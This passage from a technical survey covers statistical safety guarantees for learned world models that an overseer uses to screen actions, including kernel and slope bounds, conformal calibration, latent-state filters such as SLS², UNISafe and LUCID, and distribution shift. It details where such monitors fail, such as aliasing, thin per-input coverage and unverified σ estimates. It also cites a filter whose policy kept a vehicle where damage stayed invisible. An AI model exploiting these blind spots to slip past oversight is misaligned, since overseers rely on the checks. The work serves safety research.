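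The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. The user controls that average by choosing a range for the random coefficients. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the samples are few and the range is too small. In the running example, the observations between 0 and 1 give no information about kernels centred at x = 2 or x = 3, so the estimate of B would depend mostly on the range the user chooses.

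The 2025 successor replaces the average with a ranking. It assumes that the true norm is one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the random functions' norms. With 1,000 random functions, the algorithm can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next largest as B. This gives 99% confidence that the chance of an underestimate is at most 10%. In a test on 200 functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm twice, but the test was favourable because the researchers built those functions from randomly placed kernels too. The algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of which was unsafe.

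The new assumption reintroduces the prior. A real system's error function is fixed, and nobody can sample from the process that produced it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they "essentially are in the Bayesian setting". They argue that any advance guess of B also restricts the possible functions, and that their method can at least correct itself as data arrive. That is an advantage where data arrive, but it doesn't help with a state that the system has never been near.

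Both algorithms also use local norms, which cover only the surroundings of the samples and are often smaller than the global norm. This speeds up exploration, since functions tend to be roughest in unsafe regions. For example, a system that multiplies its state by 0.9999 at each step converges, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 grows without bound, so a tiny change in a setting can drastically alter performance. But unsafe regions matter most to an overseer, who can't tell from a norm estimated among safe states how large the error becomes beyond them. In the running example, the local norm of the error between 0 and 1 is zero.

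#### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues would rather remove B from the safety check. Their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) allows a new setting if

> latest observation − noise limit − L × distance ≥ safety threshold

where L is a limit on the slope of the performance function. Settings that have already passed remain allowed. The Gaussian process still helps to decide which of the allowed settings to try next, so a poor kernel or a wrong β can make the search slower but can't make it unsafe. The safety guarantee involves no probability, and its proof is the same as for the envelopes in the previous section.

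The method still requires a value for L and a hard limit on the noise. Tokmak and colleagues object that both are usually unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimation is unsuitable here, because the algorithm would have to try settings not yet shown to be safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest that control engineers derive L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case.

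The advantage of the slope limit L is that people can debate whether a proposed value is reasonable. An engineer can say how much a motor's response could change per degree of temperature, and a colleague can check the figure against a data sheet. Nobody has comparable experience with RKHS norms. For a software agent, though, changing one character in a command can turn a harmless action into a destructive one, so a slope limit may be no easier to justify than a norm.

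## Conformal prediction: calibrating on held-out errors

Conformal prediction needs no slope limit, kernel or norm bound, but the next case must come from the same source as the held-out ones.

### The procedure

Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002. It works as follows:

1. Train the world model f on one part of the data and keep the rest as calibration data.
2. Choose a score, a number that is large when an observed next state disagrees with the prediction. The simplest is the absolute residual, |y − f(x, a)|.
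3. Compute the scores of the n calibration cases and sort them.
4. Choose a failure rate α and let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The threshold q is the kth smallest score, or infinity if k is larger than n.
5. For a new case, the error set contains every residual whose score is at most q. With the absolute residual, it runs from −q to q.

The calibration data must be separate because models fit their training data too well. A network that had memorised its training cases would have residuals of zero on them, so the threshold would also be zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) also describes a full version that needs no held-out data. This version retrains the model for every candidate value of the next state, which is impractical for a large neural network.

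### Why the error set covers the next case

Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent.

Suppose that the n calibration scores and the score of the new case are exchangeable, and that no two are equal. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so:

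> probability that the new score ranks among the k smallest = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The new score ranks among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, which means it is below q, the kth smallest calibration score. The error set therefore contains the residual with probability exactly k/(n + 1) if no scores are tied, and ties can only raise this probability.

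The proof never mentions the quality of the world model. A bad model has large calibration residuals and gets a wide error set.

In the running example, with 99 calibration cases from states between 0 and 1 and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95. The model error is zero in those states, so each score is the absolute value of the noise, spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The 95th smallest score is about 0.095, so the error set is ±0.095. It contains about 95% of residuals at any state between 0 and 1.

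At x = 3 the residual lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the same error set never contains it. The overseer expects a next state of at most 2.495 and lets the system exceed its limit of 3.2. The theorem is still true, because a case at x = 3 doesn't come from the same source as the calibration data. But the conformal band has the same width everywhere, so it gives no warning of the problem, whereas a slope limit or a norm bound at least produces a wider band at x = 3. Weighted and adaptive versions try to correct for a change of source, but they need other assumptions or give a weaker guarantee.

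### No noise limit, but no separate bound on the model error

Rare shocks do much less damage in conformal prediction than in set membership, where one violation of the noise limit can permanently rule out the true model. The errors from a loading door that opens once in 10,000 steps count towards the 5% that the overseer has accepted. The noise can also be Gaussian or have heavier tails.

The method bounds the residual rather than the model error, so the threshold in the example stays near 0.095 however much data the overseer collects, even though the model error between 0 and 1 is zero.

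Bounding the model error itself again requires an assumption about the noise. If the noise is symmetric around zero at every state, then at least half the time it doesn't cancel any of the model error, which leaves the residual at least as large as the model error. The model error can therefore exceed q at most twice as often as the residual does, which is at most 10% of the time for α = 0.05.

### Coverage for individual cases

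No method can guarantee 95% coverage at every individual input, for every distribution, and still return informative prediction sets. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapted a lemma by Lei and Wasserman to prove a sharper version. If a method does guarantee this coverage, then at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability, it must return an infinitely long set with probability at least 95%.

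The proof resembles the bump argument. We choose a region so small that the dataset probably contains no case from it, and suppose that the next states there are spread over an enormous range. This hardly changes the distribution of datasets, so the method must return nearly the same sets as before. But those sets must now cover 95% of that range.

Vovk's version for discrete outcomes is just as discouraging. If the next state is either "file kept" or "file deleted", both outcomes must appear in the prediction set at least 95% of the time, even for commands that never delete anything. An overseer who blocked every command whose set included "file deleted" would block nearly all commands. Barber and colleagues showed that guaranteeing coverage for every group above a given size, instead of for every individual input, hardly helps.

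Vovk's conditional version of conformal prediction can protect a few named categories. It compares a new case only with calibration cases in the same category, so the rank argument applies within each category. In the mixture where the small system spends 5% of its time at x = 3, calibrating separately leaves the error set between 0 and 1 at about plus or minus 0.095. At x = 3, the smallest usable number of calibration cases is 19, which gives an error set of about plus or minus 1.09, and the overseer correctly blocks the action. With one threshold for all states, the same protection required plus or minus 1.09 everywhere. But collecting 19 cases at x = 3 takes about 380 cases overall, and the system exceeded its limit in each of those 19. If such outcomes are harmful, the data have to come from a simulator or a test site.

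Marginal coverage implies a weaker guarantee for most inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that for any δ, a share of at least 1 − δ of inputs has coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage falls to 0%. This matches the mixture, where 5% of cases are at x = 3 and a single threshold of 0.1 covers none of them.

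A second bound uses the variance of coverage across inputs. In tests of four conformal methods on four standard datasets, the estimated variance was between 0.007 and 0.015. A variance of 0.01 would raise the 50% figure to 65%. The estimates may be too high, because Colombo computes coverage at each input from very few neighbours. With five neighbours and perfectly even coverage of 95%, chance alone would produce an apparent variance of 0.0095. Even so, the bound doesn't identify which inputs have poor coverage, and a monitored system may encounter those inputs more often than they appear in the calibration data.

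### The luck of the calibration draw

The marginal guarantee averages coverage over calibration sets, so it does not ensure good coverage for the one set an overseer has. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes the worst case, in which a method could have 0% coverage for a fraction α of datasets and 100% for the rest, and still meet its marginal guarantee.

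Split conformal prediction can't fail in this way when the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Vovk proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the true failure rate is at most

> α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The failure rate exceeds some level E only if unusually few calibration scores fall in the worst fraction E of the score distribution. The number of scores in that fraction is binomial, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it falls far below its average.

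With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 12.3 percentage points, so the formula guarantees coverage of only 82.7%. Vovk also uses the binomial distribution directly, which gives about 91%. The difference matters most at small failure rates, where Hoeffding's inequality is crude. With Vovk's simple recipe, an overseer needs more than 599 calibration cases to guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. Under the binomial calculation, 59 are enough if the overseer uses the largest score as the threshold. That threshold is too low only if all 59 scores fall outside the worst 5% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

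| Permitted failure rate | Fewest calibration cases, marginal guarantee | Fewest cases for 95% confidence in the set at hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The middle column follows from the rank formula, because k ≤ n only if n ≥ 1/α − 1. At these minimum sizes the threshold is the largest score, so a single unusual case determines the width of every error set.

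Splitting a 5% failure budget evenly over 50 steps leaves 0.1% for each, so each step's bound needs the 999 calibration points in the third row. With 998 points the threshold would be infinite and the overseer would have to block everything.

### Successive steps are not exchangeable

If a robot records 1,000 transitions in one run, they are not exchangeable. Their order matters because each one starts where the last one ended. The errors are usually dependent too. If a patch of wet floor makes the world model wrong at one step, the model will probably be wrong at the next step as well. The running example is an exception. Between 0 and 1 its residuals are pure noise, independent from step to step, so the rank argument still applies there, because it needs only the scores to be exchangeable.

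Shuffling a log before splitting it makes the held-out cases exchangeable with the rest of the log, but not with the cases the overseer will meet later.

Some dependence does little harm if there are enough data. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, bound the coverage lost when a pretrained model is calibrated on a single series whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. For any gap τ, the loss is at most

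> τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

where β(τ) measures how far two parts of the series separated by τ steps are from being independent. In their simulation, each noise value shares random shocks with the t values before it, so values more than t steps apart are independent. Taking τ = t makes the second term zero. With t = 10, the loss is at most 1 percentage point for 999 calibration points and 10 points for 99. They also prove that no bound of this kind can be better by more than a constant factor.

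But an overseer seldom knows β. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) notes that conditions of this type can be difficult to verify and may fail even for simple processes with short memory, and it derives bounds from a different measure of dependence. The requirement that behaviour stay the same is harder to avoid, because an agent that finishes one job and starts another may enter states absent from the calibration series.

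The usual remedy is to treat a whole trajectory as one case and calibrate on its largest error, as Cleaveland and colleagues do. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) does this for errors in state estimates. Errors within a trajectory can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the trajectories are exchangeable, for example because each starts from an independent draw of the initial conditions and follows the same controller.

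Suppose the small system starts at x = 1 and runs for four steps, which keeps it between 0 and 1. An error set of plus or minus 0.095 contains each residual with probability 95%, but contains all four with probability only 81%. Calibrating on the largest residual of each run raises the threshold to about 0.099, which covers all four steps with probability 95%. The set is only slightly wider here. The bigger drawback is that 100 runs of 50 steps now count as 100 calibration cases instead of 5,000.

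### Scores scaled by expected error

The plain residual score gives every state the same width. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) notes that a planner therefore cannot use this width to steer a robot towards places where the model is more reliable.

A scaled score divides the residual by an estimate σ(x, a) of its typical size, learned from data outside the calibration set. The error set becomes plus or minus q × σ(x, a), so it is wider where σ is larger. For states with several variables, *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together. The score is rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, where r is the vector of residuals. The error set is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions where the network expects larger errors. The paper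 applies this method to a learned representation of camera images, but the calculation is the same for ordinary states.

In the mixture with 5% of cases at x = 3, suppose σ is 0.1 for x between 0 and 1, and 1.1 at x = 3. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold for the scaled scores is about 0.96.

| | Between 0 and 1 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error set with the plain score | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |
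| Coverage with the plain score | 100% | 0% |
| Error set with the scaled score | ±0.096 | ±1.06 |
| Coverage with the scaled score | 96% | 78% |

With the scaled score, the predicted range for the next state at x = 3 extends to 3.46, and the overseer blocks the action. Both scores have 95% marginal coverage, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish between them.

All the improvement comes from σ, which nothing certifies. The rank argument works for any score function chosen without the calibration data, even one that uses random numbers for σ. Nath and colleagues say their covariance model "is not assumed to be calibrated". If the small system's data came only from states between 0 and 1, nothing in the training would require the network to output a large σ at x = 3. It might do so anyway, but it could equally output 0.1 and leave the overseer with the original mistake.

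Colombo's measurements suggest that the benefits of scaling can be limited even where data exist. Scaling changed the estimated variance of coverage by at most 0.001 on each of the four datasets. It shortened the average interval by 15% on a dataset about crime in communities, but doubled the average number of labels in a prediction set, from 1.9 to 3.8, on one about forest cover.

### Conformal reachability

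The conformal reachability method of Ma and colleagues combines these pieces in a safety check over many steps. They start with a fixed policy and a learned model of the dynamics. For each calibration run, they feed the model its own predictions from the initial state onwards and compare the predicted state at step t with the true one. The threshold for step t therefore measures the accumulated error directly, so they don't need to know a Lipschitz constant or multiply one-step errors by it, as the growth formula requires.

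For a new initial state, the predicted state at each step plus or minus that step's threshold gives a set of possible states. A verification program checks that none of these sets touches the unsafe region. Ma and colleagues repeat the check for 2,000 fresh initial states and convert the share that pass into a lower limit on the probability of a safe run:

> (share that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

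Here N is the number of fresh states, α is the failure rate of the conformal bound over the whole run, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of initial states. They used α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If all 2,000 states pass, the three factors are 0.97, 0.9 and 0.95, and their product gives the ceiling of 83%. The conformal factor of 0.9 lowers the ceiling the most. Reducing α to 0.01 would raise the ceiling to about 91%, but an even split over 50 steps would then need at least 4,999 calibration runs instead of 499. With their 1,000 runs and α = 0.1, an even split can cover at most 100 steps.

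To make the policy easy to verify, the training objective combines the usual reward with penalties for wide error sets and for predicted sets that include unsafe states. The horizon grows as training succeeds. During this stage, a separate network predicts the widths of the error sets, because the sorting step in conformal prediction doesn't suit gradient-based training. The final thresholds come from the calibration runs.

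In seven simulated settings, including cart-pole balancing, lane following and drone flight, the resulting policies generally had stronger verified safety than policies from five other training methods. Two of those methods did as well on some drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to hover almost in place, while the new method's drones kept flying towards the goal. In other tasks, some competing methods earned more reward but had much weaker safety.

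The experiments suit conformal prediction unusually well because a simulator can supply thousands of independent runs from the same distribution of initial states. The method also assumes that the overseer can observe the full state, and its thresholds hold only for the policy that generated the calibration runs. Adversarially robust versions and conformal policy control try to relax this last restriction.

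## World models that predict in a learned representation

In the examples so far, the state was a list of quantities with known meanings, such as position. An overseer that watches through a camera has only images. Many current world models therefore use a network called the encoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state, instead of the next image, from the current latent state and the action. A third network, the classifier, labels latent states as safe or unsafe.

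In one task from Nath and colleagues, the encoder compresses a colour image of about 150,000 values into five numbers. The latent state also includes the change in those numbers since the previous image, so that it can reflect speed.

When the next image arrives, the overseer can encode it and subtract the prediction to get a latent residual, which conformal prediction can bound in the usual way. But the overseer needs to judge the world correctly, and a small latent error doesn't guarantee that.

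### Zero latent error and a wrong verdict

Suppose a camera shows both the state x of the small system and a clock, and the encoder keeps the clock reading and drops x. The latent model only has to add one tick per step, so its error is always zero. Conformal calibration returns a threshold of zero, which is a correct bound on that error.

If the clock shows the same time, x = 0.5 and x = 3 have the same latent state. Without noise, the next state is 0.4 from x = 0.5 and 3.4 from x = 3, which is over the limit of 3.2. The classifier receives the same input in both cases, so the overseer has to allow both actions or block both. This is called aliasing, and no improvement to the latent model or the classifier can fix it.

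The clock is an artificial example, but training can push an encoder in this direction because it often rewards latent states that are easy to predict. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) cites a finding that an encoder can do perfectly on this objective while discarding every unstable part of a system's motion. In the small system, the instability above x = 1.67 is what makes x = 3 dangerous.

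An encoder that maps every image to the same vector would have zero prediction error. Nath and colleagues rule this out with a training term that spreads the latent states into a roughly Gaussian distribution. This forces the encoder to keep some information about the images, but that information may not include x.

### Encoding, dynamics and classifier errors

Let m be the true safety margin of the next state, which in the small system is 3.2 minus that state. Let z be the latent state encoded from the next image, p the predicted latent state, and c(z) the margin that the classifier assigns to z. Several real states may share the latent state z, so choose one of them as a reference and call its true margin m_ref. Then:

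> m − c(p) = [m − m_ref] + [m_ref − c(z)] + [c(z) − c(p)]

The first bracket is the encoding error, the second is the classifier error, and the third is the effect of the dynamics error on the verdict. If the classifier's output changes by at most K per unit of latent distance, the third bracket is at most K times the latent error, so a bound on latent error limits this bracket but not the other two.

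In the clock example, suppose the reference is the next state 0.4, which has a margin of 2.8, and the classifier has learned this value exactly. For the system at x = 3, the classifier and dynamics errors are zero, but the encoding error is −0.2 − 2.8 = −3.0. A cautious overseer would have to subtract 3.0 from the classifier's 2.8, which leaves −0.2, and would block the action at x = 0.5 as well.

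Mootz and colleagues describe two earlier results that turn this reasoning into a certificate. Lutkus and colleagues showed in 2025 that a certificate on latent states also holds for the real system if it includes a margin proportional to the largest dynamics error in a region. An earlier paper by Mootz and other co-authors added a second margin for the encoding error, which is the largest drop in safety between true states that share a latent state. Computing either margin requires the true states, which are available from a simulator but not from a log of images.

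### Hazards that the camera misses

Some information never reaches the encoder. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested two such cases on a real robot arm. In one, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter that used only colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used infrared images lifted it every time.

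A simple classifier on the encoded colour images was right 87% of the time, but most of the images were safe. When safe and unsafe cases were weighted equally, its accuracy was only 63%. An overseer who saw only the overall accuracy would have had little warning of this. Kim and colleagues prefer to estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes, which was about 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

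They also trained a model that took only colour images as input but had to reconstruct the infrared ones during training. This model's filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though generally earlier than the infrared filter and at more variable temperatures. The training can't have added information to a colour image. The training seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan helps, but not how hot the wax is.

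In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heated up inside a hot zone but looked burnt only after leaving it. The filter trained on colour images learned to keep the vehicle inside the zone, where the damage never became visible, and its world model rated this policy as safe.

The second robot task was to tilt an opaque bottle, which was either empty or filled with rice, without spilling any. The camera can show a spill but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that used a touch sensor in both training and operation made this mistake only once.

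Kim and colleagues then used the 50 spills to calibrate each filter's intervention threshold, aiming to let through 12% of spill-causing actions. The colour-only filter had to intervene when the predicted spill probability was 2% or more, and the filter with touch when it was 24% or more.

| Share of 50 trials in which the filter allowed pouring | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled bottle | 14% | 14% |
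| Empty bottle | 18% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12% target. The colour-only filter allowed pouring about equally often from full and empty bottles, as one would expect if it couldn't tell them apart. Calibration made it safe by making it refuse nearly everything. An overseer who saw only the error rate on spills would have rated the two filters equally good.

### The cost of aliasing in refused actions

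Mootz and colleagues measure how much unnecessary refusal a representation causes. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazardous case. To reject every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse these safe cases, so the overlap is the lowest rate of unnecessary refusal it can achieve.

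The researchers tested three filter designs in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball past a block. Sensors give the ball's position and speed, but only the camera shows the block. The first design puts a classifier on the planner's own latent state. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The researchers compared the filters on 3,000 episodes of random actions and calibrated each to accept 2% of hazards.

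A harder test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

| | Planner's latent state | Safety labels added to training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
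| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder left it out of the latent state. The filter using that state treated both scenes of every pair the same way, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. It still met the 2% target because most hazards in the data involved walls, which it could detect from the ball's position. This is the weakness of marginal coverage again, but calibrating separately for block hazards would only have made this filter refuse more scenes.

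Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of episodes ended in a collision. With the separate safety encoder, it still reached 72%, and collisions fell to 7% of episodes. An overseer with its own encoder therefore did much better than one that relied on the planner's encoder, at least in this one maze.

The overlap figure depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of latent cells lowered it to 84–86% for the planner's latent state and 37% for the safety encoder, but didn't change their ranking. The figure isn't a limit on every possible filter, because a trained classifier can separate cases within a cell if their latent states differ at all.

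### SLS²: calibrating three parts separately

Nath and colleagues' system, SLS², plans robot movements from camera images and calibrates three parts of the check. It bounds the latent error with the scaled ellipsoids described in the previous section. It also fits an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration latent states and keeps every plan inside it, so that the planner stays close to the calibration data. For the classifier, it uses held-out images of violations to set a threshold that limits the probability of a new violation passing to a chosen level.

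The planner then computes a reachable tube and a feedback controller for each plan. The whole tube must stay inside the familiar region and on the safe side of the classifier's threshold.

The researchers tested SLS² on three simulated tasks, each with 35 random start-goal pairs. One version of the planner had the same classifier and familiar region but no tubes.

| Share of runs without a violation | SLS² | Same constraints, no tubes | No constraints |
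|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm avoiding a folded position | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Arm carrying a cube below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 54% |

The allowance for latent error clearly helped in the cube and rope tasks, but the theorem guarantees much less than these results might suggest. The tube contains the actual latent path with a chosen probability, provided that errors while the controller runs are exchangeable with the calibration errors. To support this assumption, the researchers calibrate on varied rollouts they consider similar to those in planning. But those rollouts came from other controllers, and a planner tends to select over-optimistic predictions, so the assumption may not hold.

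The theorem covers only the latent tube. Even if the tube holds, the classifier can miss a violation, and its own guarantee applies to images from the same distribution as the calibration images, not to the ones a planner steers towards. Neither guarantee measures the information the encoder discards. In the rope task, the researchers set the failure rate at 40%, so the highest probability the theorem can guarantee for the tube holding is 60%. The perfect safety record in that task is an experimental result and does not follow from the certificate.

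### Unfamiliar predictions

Checking whether a predicted latent state resembles the training data can miss errors, because world models tend to predict states that do. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden zones. When the world model simulated the car driving into that zone, the car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. The predicted latent state was ordinary, so checking it alone would not reveal the error in the transition.

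The UNISafe filter therefore examines the transition between latent states. It trains several networks on the same data to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where the networks have to extrapolate, and the filter treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a version that checked only how familiar the latent state looked. SLS²'s familiar region also checks only latent states, so it may have the same weakness.

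In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and in 20% with UNISafe.

UNISafe uses conformal prediction to set its disagreement threshold. The calibration data contain only familiar situations, because nobody has labelled examples of unfamiliar ones. The threshold therefore limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar ones it catches. Seo and colleagues claim statistical assurance only for this component, not for the whole filter.

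Disagreement among the networks can't reveal aliasing either, because they all receive the same latent state. If the encoder represents full and empty bottles identically, each network learns that tilting sometimes causes a spill, so their predictions agree. UNISafe excludes this shared uncertainty by design because it is meant to detect gaps in the training data.

### Planning against the worst plausible outcome

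*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses the uncertainty that UNISafe leaves out. In its main example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may flip or fall depending on how slippery the spatula is, which the camera can't show. The world model outputs a probability distribution over next latent states, whose spread reflects hidden causes like this one. The paper's method, LUCID, searches near this distribution for the worst plausible outcome and chooses actions that remain safe under it.

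Conformal calibration sets how far the search may go. For each held-out trajectory, the researchers compare the predicted distribution with the one the encoder produces after receiving the next image, and record the largest difference over all steps. A second calibrated threshold excludes latent states unlike those in the training data. Without this second threshold, the search found implausible disasters everywhere, and the system never completed a simulated task of sliding one block onto another.

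A standard policy failed in 54% of runs there, and a filter based on the model's average predictions didn't change that rate. The full method, LUCID, cut failures to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%. On the real robot with the egg, LUCID's safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

A latent error bound can cover a hidden cause only if the encoder records its effects. LUCID can help with the kind of aliasing in the bottle task because a spill changes the next latent state. The model can therefore learn that the same tilt has two possible results, and the calibration data contain both. In the clock example, x never affects the latent state, so the model cannot learn about it and the bound cannot be calibrated to account for it.

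Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the search can't find outcomes the world model never learned to represent. They add that the search moves predictions away from the calibration data, which may weaken the coverage guarantee.

### Why noise and slope limits are hard to justify

All of these systems use conformal calibration. Set membership and kernel methods would need limits on noise and on slope or norm that are hard to justify for latent states.

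Latent coordinates have no unit, so their noise can't be bounded by physical limits the way wind gusts can. If the encoder multiplied its outputs by ten and the later networks adjusted, the latent residuals would be ten times as large, but the overseer would reach the same verdicts. Retraining can change the scale, so experience with one model is little help in setting the noise limit for the next.

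If one latent state stands for both a full and an empty bottle, the noise limit also has to cover the difference between a spill and no spill, so the limit is too wide to rule out many models.

A slope limit requires that nearby latent states represent similar situations. This fails for Mootz and colleagues' pairs of hazardous and safe scenes. In the planner's latent space, the two scenes in a pair were typically about 1/80,000 as far apart as hazardous scenes from different pairs. A slope limit high enough to allow safety to change over so short a distance would barely constrain how it changes elsewhere.

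Seo and Bajcsy replaced LUCID's measure with the straight-line distance between latent states, calibrated it in the same way, and tested it on simulated cars whose unsafe states they could compute exactly. When a disturbance randomly reversed the steering, the resulting filter declared 79% of safe states unsafe, compared with 4% for LUCID. When the disturbance pushed the car sideways and lengthwise, the filter missed 25% of unsafe states, compared with 7% for LUCID.

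LUCID's own measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions. Rescaling the latent coordinates doesn't change it, which removes the problem of units. But it compares a prediction with an outcome for one input, while a slope limit bounds how much the error can change from one input to another.

An engineer can compute a slope limit for the learned networks, since their weights are known. This isn't enough to bound the error, which also depends on how the world and the camera behave. The same problem arises with kernel methods, because the norm B also depends on the distances between latent states.

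The number of dimensions adds to the difficulty. Covering a region with five observations per coordinate, as in the earlier example of a slope limit, would take about 60 quadrillion observations for SLS²'s 24-number latent states, and far more for LUCID's, which have about a thousand numbers.

A partial remedy is to keep measured quantities as separate entries in the latent state. Mootz and colleagues' safety encoder stores the ball's measured position and velocity alongside 16 numbers extracted from the images. Engineers could justify noise and slope limits for the measured entries, but the block appears only in the other 16.

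### States described in text

A world model that works in language, such as SafePred's, can also lose important information when it encodes a state. A description of the screen may leave out which services depend on the installed version of Python, so two computers with the same description can react very differently to an upgrade. Distance is no easier to define for descriptions than for images, because "the file was kept" and "the file was deleted" differ by one word but describe opposite outcomes.

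Calibrating on harmful cases, as Kim and colleagues did with the spills, could still work because it requires only a risk score and a set of held-out actions that caused harm. Letting through at most 2% of harmful actions requires at least 49 of these held-out cases. They would have to come from a test environment and resemble the harmful actions the agent will produce in use.

In software, unlike in a kitchen, an overseer with the right permissions can read the list of dependencies or the contents of a directory directly instead of inferring them from a screenshot. This can remove much of the encoding error if someone knows in advance which facts matter.

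## Distribution shift: what changes and what each bound loses

An overseer may calibrate a world model of a warehouse robot in March and still rely on it in October. By then the robot may work in another aisle, where it meets different states and takes different actions. Its tyres may have worn, which changes the dynamics, so it travels further after the same braking command. The floor may also be busier, which changes the noise, because people jolt the robot more often. These changes damage the three kinds of bound in different ways. The next section covers shifts that a monitored system can cause by its own choices.

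Covariate shift is a change in only the states and actions. Angelopoulos and colleagues define it as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of outcomes for each input the same. Worn tyres and extra jolts change the outcomes for a given state and action, so methods built for covariate shift don't cover them.

### The running example under each change

Suppose the system moves to x = 3, or the model error between x = 0 and x = 1 rises from 0 to 0.3, or the noise range doubles to plus or minus 0.2. The overseer keeps its old data and settings.

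| Change | Set membership, K = 0.5 | Kernel bound, B = 1.62 | Conformal threshold of 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System moves to x = 3 | ±1.1, valid | ±1.61, valid | Coverage falls from 95% to 0% |
| Model error between 0 and 1 rises to 0.3 | False | False | Coverage falls to 0% |
| Noise doubles | Valid for the model error, but the noise allowance is too small | The same | Coverage falls to 47.5% |

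The first row follows from the earlier sections. The set-membership and kernel bounds are valid at x = 3 only because K and B happen to be correct there. The conformal threshold stays at 0.095, although the error is 1.0.

When the dynamics change, old observations no longer describe the current system, and mixing them with new data affects each method differently. Suppose half the data come from before the change, with residuals between −0.1 and 0.1, and half from after it, with residuals between 0.2 and 0.4. The feasible set becomes empty after a few observations, because no single model error is within 0.1 of all the residuals. A kernel estimate averages the two groups to about 0.15, and its uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, so its band narrows until it excludes the true error of 0.3. Conformal prediction does best here, with a threshold that rises to 0.38 and covers 90% of new cases,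 but only once half its data are new.

A change in the noise doesn't affect the model error, so whatever the old data established about that error remains true. But if the noise limit rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the 0.1 that the overseer adds for noise is too small. If the overseer keeps using 0.1 as the limit, each new observation has a 50% chance of ruling out the true model. If the noise shrinks instead, the bounds still hold but are wider than necessary.

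### Limits on drift for set membership and kernels

A set-membership bound can survive changing dynamics if someone can limit how fast they change. Let D be the most that the model error at any state can change in one step. An observation made some time ago then limits the present error less tightly:

> upper limit at x now = the smallest value of r_i + W + K × |x − x_i| + D × age_i over all observations

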